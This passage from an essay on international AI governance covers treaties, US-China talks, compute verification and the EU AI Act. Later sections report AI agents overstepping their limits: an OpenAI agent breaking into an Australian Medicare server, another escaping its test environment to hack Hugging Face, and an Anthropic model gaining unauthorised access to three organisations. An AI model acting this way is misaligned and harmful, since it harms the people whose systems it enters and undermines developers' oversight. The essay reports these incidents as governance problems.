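Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, applied the idea to countries in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). Having more countries makes it harder to find a deal that suits everyone, to notice cheating and to punish it. If two countries agree to stop training larger models and one cheats, the other can retaliate by resuming training, which hurts only the cheater. If ten countries agree and one cheats, a country that resumes training also endangers the eight others that kept their word.

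Cheating is harder to notice because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. If each of *n* states watches every other, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If every state monitors every other, two states make one pair, ten make 45 and 128 make 8,128. A shared inspectorate greatly reduces the work, because with 128 states it has only 128 to monitor, but the states then have to agree on who runs it.

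Large groups are even slower when every member has a veto. If each state has a 95% chance of accepting a text and they decide independently, two states will both accept it about 90% of the time, while 128 states will all accept it about 0.1% of the time.

The size of the leading state also affects what kind of agreement forms. In *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), a formal model of states that contribute to a common good, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition whose members contribute little. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and so seems to be a very large leading state, for which the model would predict a demanding agreement among a few countries. But the model assumes that the leading state wants the common good, and the US government hasn't yet decided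 that it wants a limit.

### Why two rivals may be the hardest case

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) examines competitions where "winning is more important than doing well". In such a competition, a state may refuse a deal that would make it better off because the deal would help its rival more. Snidal showed that this concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle when there are only two states but matters much less when there are many, because two states that cooperate both get ahead of the rest.

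An example shows why. Suppose that a deal would give state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 2. Each state gives a weight of 1 − *r* to its own gain, *g*, and a weight of *r* to the difference between its own gain and the average gain of the others, *ḡ*. The deal is worth

$$(1-r)g + r(g-\bar{g}) = g - r\bar{g}$$

At *r* = 0 a state cares only about its own gain, and at *r* = 1 it cares only about doing better than the others. With two states, the deal is worth 2 − 3*r* to B, so B refuses once *r* exceeds 2/3. If there are also eight bystander states that gain nothing, the average gain of the nine states other than B is 3/9, and the deal is worth 2 − *r*/3 to B. That is at least 5/3 for any *r*, so B always accepts. The deal is worth −5*r*/9 to each bystander, so each has a reason to ask to join.

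This result depends on B caring equally about all nine. The American government probably doesn't worry about a Brazilian lead in AI as much as a Chinese one. If B gives its rival a share *w* of its concern and the bystanders the rest, it refuses once *r* exceeds 2/(3*w*):

| Share of B's concern about its rival | B refuses if r is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.89 |
| 50% | B always accepts |
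| 11% (all nine count equally) | B always accepts |

Bystanders therefore help only if the main rivals see them as serious competitors. At present Washington seems to be near the top of the table. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Bessent leads the American side in the talks with China.

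Even very competitive states can usually find some division of the gains that both accept. At *r* = 0.8, B refuses the original deal, but if A gives up 0.25 of its gain, both are better off with the deal. Any split of the 5 points that gives B between 2.22 and 2.78 would work. Concern for relative gains shrinks the range of acceptable deals, so the two states need a fairly precise idea of what each would gain, and nobody can measure the gains from an AI agreement that precisely.

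States also have to choose among the deals they could both accept. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that they first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier because a cheater has more future cooperation to lose, but bargaining gets harder because the terms will last, which gives states more reason to hold out for better ones.

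An AI limit would raise this problem immediately. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries agreed to a fixed ceiling on capability, China would reach it about seven months after the United States, and the American lead would disappear. If they agreed to halve their pace, China would take about 14 months to cover the same gap. The United States should therefore prefer a limit on pace and China a ceiling, even if both want to slow down. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November limits pace, while the limit Altman and Brockman proposed works more like a ceiling, at least until developers agree to raise it.

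### Few producers and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful treaty on a dangerous technology. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It required them to halve production before the end of the century, and they later agreed to end production almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

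A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But the industry was already this concentrated when DuPont was fighting restrictions, a decade before the treaty, which suggests that having few producers was not enough to bring about an agreement.

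DuPont's interests changed in the meantime. In the 1970s American customers and regulators turned against CFC sprays, while European governments let their companies carry on. DuPont and its American competitors lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban on sprays. The ban also left them with too many factories, which kept prices and profits low. Since DuPont had already lost business to foreign competitors under a national rule, it had good reason to want an international one.

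DuPont also stood to make money from substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research because the substitutes would cost five to ten times as much and nobody would pay more while CFCs were available. Only governments could create a market for them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the difference, because the chemical was a small part of the price. If DuPont sold only a quarter as much of a substitute at six times the price, its revenue would rise by half. It would also have fewer competitors, because the substitutes required advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment.

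DuPont had known about the substitutes for years, so they don't explain the timing either. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two of DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would do serious damage under almost all the scenarios they tested. The company also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits.

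In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas gives much of the credit to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who understood the problem in the same way and wanted the same policy. Its members worked in several countries and advised both governments and manufacturers. Haas thinks their greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the choices that other governments and companies faced.

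Haas's account suggests that the science and the threat of regulation made DuPont reconsider, and that substitutes made a limit on CFCs profitable. Concentration seems to have done little to cause DuPont's decision, but it amplified the effect, because rivals had to consider a market in which the biggest producer was abandoning CFCs. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but they reluctantly accepted a limit. With only one case, nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

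AI development is similarly concentrated but lacks most of the other conditions that helped produce the ozone agreement. Its researchers form a close international network, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and they have no measurement as striking as the ozone hole. No developer has a safer product that it could sell at six times the price once governments banned the dangerous one. The nearest equivalent may be a developer that has already paid for good safeguards and would benefit if its competitors had to pay too.

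### How nuclear suppliers agreed

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that used heavy water from the United States. Other suppliers were competing to sell similar technology, and each could argue that if it refused a customer, another country would make the sale.

In 1975, the United States invited six other nuclear suppliers (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany) to secret talks in London. The seven reached an understanding by January 1976. The group had grown to 15 by the time it published common guidelines in 1978. Buyers of listed items had to accept international inspection of the items, protect them from theft and promise not to make explosives with them. Suppliers also agreed to be careful about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

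The small number of suppliers helped. France hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could take part in an informal group of seven without signing anything. The group also included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were bitter rivals. Snidal's argument explains why their rivalry didn't prevent agreement. Two rivals can cooperate quite easily to keep something from everyone else. Both already had thousands of warheads, and neither gained on the other by keeping the bomb from Pakistan or South Korea.

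The guidelines had a modest effect. South Korea gave up its purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976, and France withdrew from a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978, but the United States had pressed hard in both cases, so the guidelines were only part of the reason. West Germany went ahead with a deal to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment technology. France and West Germany also blocked a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. The group, which did not meet between 1978 and 1991, adopted that rule only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

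The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members and still decides by consensus. It has dealt with a much larger market than the original seven did, but any member can block a rule change. China, for instance, has opposed India's membership for years.

The United States and China could make a similar agreement about AI. Neither gains if a terrorist group can use a model to design a virus, so they could agree not to release models with that ability unless the safeguards work. However, China might have to restrict its developers more than the United States would, because the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese, and a safeguard on a downloadable model is easy to remove.

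### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, show how negotiations among many parties can go. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject. A group of government experts began formal meetings in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

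On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

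The number of parties is probably not the main reason it took thirteen years to agree to start writing. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Most countries were willing to go faster, but the consensus rule let a few military powers slow them down. Most of those powers would also have belonged to a much smaller group.

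Large groups of governments can reach agreement quickly if they don't require consensus. In October 1996, after talks on landmines stalled under the same convention, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty was still useful because almost any government can contribute to a ban by giving up its own landmines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few frontier developers.

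### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The limited results of AI talks between the United States and China suggest that agreement is not easy even with only two governments. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The most important result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the other outcomes as modest.

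More than two years passed after the Geneva meeting without another official AI dialogue (Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China's foreign ministry confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, predicted that the two sides would try to settle basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

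American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

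Trump and Xi accepted the alert system at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in its report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026). A bigger difficulty is that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

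In November Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Comparing tests could be useful even without a treaty, because two governments that run different tests can't easily agree that a model is dangerous. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

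Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve a person in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out "major military actions" by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to check whether an officer or a program chose a target.

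The two governments have made these promises in areas where neither expects to gain an advantage over the other. A hotline helps both sides equally, and both would lose from an accidental nuclear war. They have made no public progress on limits to frontier training, where the United States could lose its lead, and they excluded chip controls from their talks in September. This is roughly what one would expect from Snidal's argument, but the long gap in the talks may be due as much to the change of American president in 2025 as to the two countries' rivalry.

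Some Chinese experts think governments should start with narrow agreements. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, cites one who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. The expert recommends technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises, and warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An incident channel would be most valuable in that case, if someone who understood the malfunction was available to answer.

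Whether fewer governments make agreement easier depends on institutions as well as trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' agreements will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Having only two parties doesn't help much if neither has assigned anyone to carry out what they agree.

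### How a treaty could check compliance

Several people have written much more ambitious plans. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the threshold in California's SB 53, and monitors runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

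At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

The threshold is low because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. The plan would verify compliance by tracking chips from the factory, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, and that restriction is far harder to verify than the number of chips. Two host governments could start the agreement, but thousands of universities and companies around the world have more than 16 advanced chips, so it would eventually need nearly every government.

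Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would hand over a description of its training runs. The inspectors would then repeat short pieces of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest that the developer was hiding something.

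The sample can be surprisingly small. If a developer secretly uses a share *f* of its chips and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If the developer uses 10% of its chips for a secret run, checking 44 gives a 99% chance of catching it, whether the data centre has 2,000 chips or 200,000. But the method can't find an undeclared data centre, and the wide range of estimates for smuggled chips suggests that a government could hide some. Scientists can detect production that violates the ozone treaty by measuring the air, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China.

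*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a system that relies less on the few host countries. An international organisation would audit how each government regulates its developers, rather than inspect the developers itself, much as the UN's aviation agency audits countries' safety oversight. Member countries would refuse to import products that used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could deny it chips. A large group of importing countries could therefore put pressure on a host government, though the United States and China could withstand a loss of trade with most of their customers for longer than those customers could.

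Other plans would concentrate AI even further. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would have the only facility in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member governments would ban large training runs everywhere else and enforce the ban by controlling compute. Staff from several countries would work inside the facility and know what it was building, so nobody would have to inspect a rival's laboratory. But both hosts would have to give up their leading developers, and whoever controlled the consortium would have enormous power.

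*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how countries could restrain rivals without a treaty. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, they could sabotage its data centres with cyberattacks or, if that failed, bomb them. Countries would monitor each other by spying instead of through inspections. This arrangement depends heavily on only a few countries hosting frontier AI, at large, visible sites, and a mistake by an intelligence agency could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists to some extent and that governments should make it more stable.

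Under a treaty between two rivals, each would have to admit the other's inspectors, or inspectors both trust, to its most valuable sites. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles in an unequal deal, with the Soviet Union giving up 1,846 and the United States 846. Each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left and accused Russia of cheating.

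Those inspectors mostly measured what came out of a factory and learned little about how to build a better missile. An inspector who checks an AI training run might see the data and methods that give a developer its lead. Shavit's approach would reduce this risk by storing fingerprints of the models instead of the models themselves, and by repeating the training on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. Building those computers would take time, but the two governments could start before they agree on any limit.

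## What countries without frontier developers can do

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and had instructions to research medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server and read non-public files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

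Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay in notifying the Australian government, using emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. After reviewing billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible, and sent the message to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

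Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Albanese couldn't easily do much more, because most of the people and records an investigator would want were in the United States. His government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

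A deadline for reporting incidents would have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California does, it would have heard about two weeks sooner. A 48-hour deadline would have cut 27 days from the 83-day delay. But 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. To shorten that period, a government would have to make developers monitor their own agents more closely, and compliance is hard to check from another continent.

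### How a large market can influence developers abroad

A government can set conditions on what foreign companies sell in its country. In a 2012 article, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the strongest form of this power the "Brussels effect". The European Union makes a rule for its own market, and multinational companies follow it everywhere because that is easier than treating Europeans separately.

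Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and the regulator must have the capacity to write and enforce complicated rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or they would change nothing. The target must be "inelastic", meaning it can't escape the rules by moving. The product must be "non-divisible", meaning a separate version for the strict market would cost too much.

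*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the EU's proposed AI Act and tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread, because some companies would change their products worldwide and some governments would copy the rules. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect. Both papers' analysis of general-purpose models was speculative, because the original proposal had no specific rules for them.

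The EU still looks strong on market size. It has about 450 million people, and multinational companies already serve most of its AI market. But frontier developers are short of chips, so a developer that left Europe could sell some of the computing power it had used there to customers elsewhere, and would lose less than its European revenue.

Regulatory capacity is a bigger problem. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The European Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the campaign group Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office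 can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Even so, a single frontier developer has far more people who understand its models.

The rules let the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model, but it might not dare to. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". A regulator whose country depends on American models, chips and military protection has to take such threats seriously.

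European users of AI are fairly inelastic, because they stay in Europe wherever a developer has its office. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider whether these users would keep buying if regulation made AI more expensive or less useful. Users can now switch to Chinese open-weight models, so an American developer can't count on keeping them. A developer's internal research is much easier to move out of European regulators' reach than its users are. OpenAI can test an unreleased agent in California without any European customers for it, and the Medicare breach shows that such an agent can still affect people abroad.

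Divisibility depends on the rule. Suppose that a developer wants to stay in the European market. Let *w* be the extra cost of following a European rule in the rest of the world too, and *d* the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe. The developer will adopt the rule everywhere if

$$w < d$$

If the EU requires a risk assessment for each new model, complying worldwide costs the developer almost nothing extra, because the same assessment covers every copy of the model. Training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive. But if the EU requires a chatbot to refuse certain requests, the developer can apply the filter only to users in Europe. That might cost $1 million, while refusing the same requests worldwide might lose it $50 million in sales. The EU therefore has a better chance of changing how developers test and secure their models than of changing what those models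 do for users elsewhere.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, a provider outside the EU must comply if its AI system affects people inside it. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A foreign provider generally also has to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

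The Act places further obligations on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed it, Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares.

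The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue (European Commission, 2026). If Anthropic earned only as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, 3% of its revenue for the year would be about $980 million, nearly a thousand times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

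A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as medical devices, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The matter was urgent because in July an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned a possible model recall (Cornelißen,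 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission then began to investigate both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). They had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient and formally requested information on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In late November, almost four months after the Commission gained its powers, it was still seeking details, including how many incidents there had been and whether they affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Washington took three days to stop access to Fable 5, though it had much less evidence about how its order would work.

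The investigation may also test the law's limits. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) argue that this exemption covers the two companies' tests. If they are right, the EU can regulate the finished model but not some of the most dangerous work that leads to it. The Commission could reply that a developer can't properly assess the risks of a model on the European market while ignoring what related models did in testing. This reading seems reasonable for models already on sale, but would be harder to apply to one that a developer only uses internally.

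### Whether companies changed what they do

European rules have led companies to change their global practice, make regional versions and withhold products. Privacy law provides the clearest example of a global change. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers around the world still use the terms of the EU's 2016 data protection regulation in their privacy policies. The AI Act had left only "faint traces", and Mistral was the only developer whose documents mentioned it explicitly.

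A later study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), found 1,394 model and dataset descriptions on Hugging Face that referred to the Act by early September 2026. About 81% of these contained little more than a short statement about compliance or who was responsible for it. A company can comply without naming the law, so these counts probably understate its influence. They also include many small publishers whose models are far from the frontier.

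For the leading developers, the EU's code of practice is better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and they can use the results of any tests they run for the EU to learn about the models they sell elsewhere. But all three had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires something similar. OpenAI's request that California recognise its European commitments is more informative, because Bradford predicted that companies already following a European rule would lobby for compatible rules at home to avoid doing the work twice.

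A regulator's order can lead a developer to offer a regional version of its product, as happened in Italy. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. When the service returned, OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, but it made neither change for Americans at the time.

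Companies have also withheld products. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models didn't yet apply in either case, and Meta's main complaint was about data protection. Still, a developer can do without European customers for a while, particularly for a new product that doesn't yet earn much.

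Small countries have less power to impose rules of their own. Australia has about 27 million people, 6% as many as the EU, and a developer might well leave rather than redesign a model for it. But Australia could require a copy of any incident report that the developer already sends to regulators in the EU or California. Sending a copy would take almost no extra work, so the developer would have little reason to leave. The weakness is that a small country would be relying on others to ask the right questions.

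The EU's influence over the rest of the world is a form of unilateralism, in which one government decides for people who can't vote it out. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because it raises costs for companies in poorer countries. The complaint is fair when a Kenyan start-up has to hire a European lawyer, but it is hard to make against a safety test in California that also protects people in Kenya.

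### How Britain lost access to the atomic bomb

Regulating its own market doesn't help a country if the developers' home government stops them from selling there. Britain faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when the United States cut it off from the nuclear weapons technology it had helped to create.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a uranium bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that the bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the American government to take the idea seriously. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain joined the American project and sent scientists to Los Alamos. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The next year Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue this collaboration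 after the war.

These were secret agreements between leaders, and most of Congress didn't know about them. After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't even find their copy of the 1944 agreement. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to share secret nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain.

British ministers were already considering their own atomic bomb programme. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain had to have the bomb "whatever it costs", partly because of how the American secretary of state had just talked to him. A small group of ministers made the formal decision in January 1947. A year later Britain gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb in return for limited technical information. It tested an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in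 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Congress then changed the law in 1958 to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Britain was the only country that qualified. It had regained access by showing that it could develop the weapons without American help, and it soon began to buy American missiles for its submarines.

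This history suggests that a promise of access from one president may not survive the next president or an act of Congress. A cut-off can also push a capable ally into building its own version, and the ally can even be rewarded for doing so. But Canada, which had also taken part in the wartime project and lost access under the same law, decided not to build a bomb, so being cut off was not enough to produce Britain's decision. Britain also had a large group of experienced scientists, and its leaders thought that a great power needed the weapon.

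Several governments may have drawn a similar lesson in June 2026, when an American order made Anthropic switch off two models. But an ally that responded as Britain did would have to match the frontier year after year instead of reaching a fixed goal once. A bomb based on a 1945 design was still a powerful deterrent in 1952, even though the Americans had better ones. If Ball is right that the cost of a given capability falls by about 90% each year, copying a 2026 model would be almost free by 2031, but nearly useless for keeping up. An ally can also download a strong model from China, an option Britain had no equivalent of in 1946.

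### Building, bargaining or joining

Many governments now pay for "sovereign" AI, meaning models or data centres under their own control. Mok (2025) argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that this weakens the Brussels effect, because each country wants its own data rules and models trained on its own language and culture. South Korea has funded several teams to compete to build a national model. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025.

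Such models are usually far from the frontier. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The Swiss model Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of the computing power that brings a developer under California's frontier AI law. It is useful for research and for languages that American companies neglect, but it couldn't replace Fable 5.

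The EU has a larger plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe would build seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, for about €30 billion. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), she also said that full technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion. The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip matched two H100s, the seven sites together would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. OpenAI alone was already using about 1.7 million, and the European sites would have to serve many companies and universities.

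*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. On that estimate, €30 billion would not be enough for Europe to reach the frontier, though €500 billion might be.

The gigafactories make more sense as insurance. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year that Europe loses access to American models, that a year without them would cost 1% of its economic output, or about €180 billion, and that its own data centres could prevent half the damage. The insurance would be worth

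$$0.05 \times €180\ \text{billion} \times 0.5 = €4.5\ \text{billion a year}$$

The plan costs €6 billion a year over five years, so it might be worth the money if the computing is also useful in normal times. All three inputs are guesses, and halving any one of them halves the value. The calculation doesn't assume that Europe can train a frontier model, because in an emergency Europe could run a downloaded one. For that, it would need chips more than it would need a European rival to OpenAI.

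Some countries have leverage over frontier developers because they control a step in the chip supply chain. Belfield points out that many of these steps have only one to three companies worldwide, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have six to 59 manufacturers each. If the United States shut its allies out of a national AI project, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines and chips and start a joint project with British and Canadian researchers.

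Belfield doubts that this threat is fully credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. Carrying it out would also take time to have an effect. If ASML stopped selling its machines, TSMC could keep using those already installed, though they would eventually need spare parts. But even a threat that isn't fully credible has some value, because a delay of a few months could matter to a government that is only seven months ahead of its rival. Washington therefore has some reason to keep these allies content.

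The remaining option is to accept dependence and try to get guarantees in return. In July 2025, the Trump administration offered to export the full range of American AI technology, from chips to models, to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", as Mok reports. China made a rival offer three days later that put more emphasis on sharing technology and on the United Nations. A country could use this competition to get better terms, but then neither power might fully trust it.

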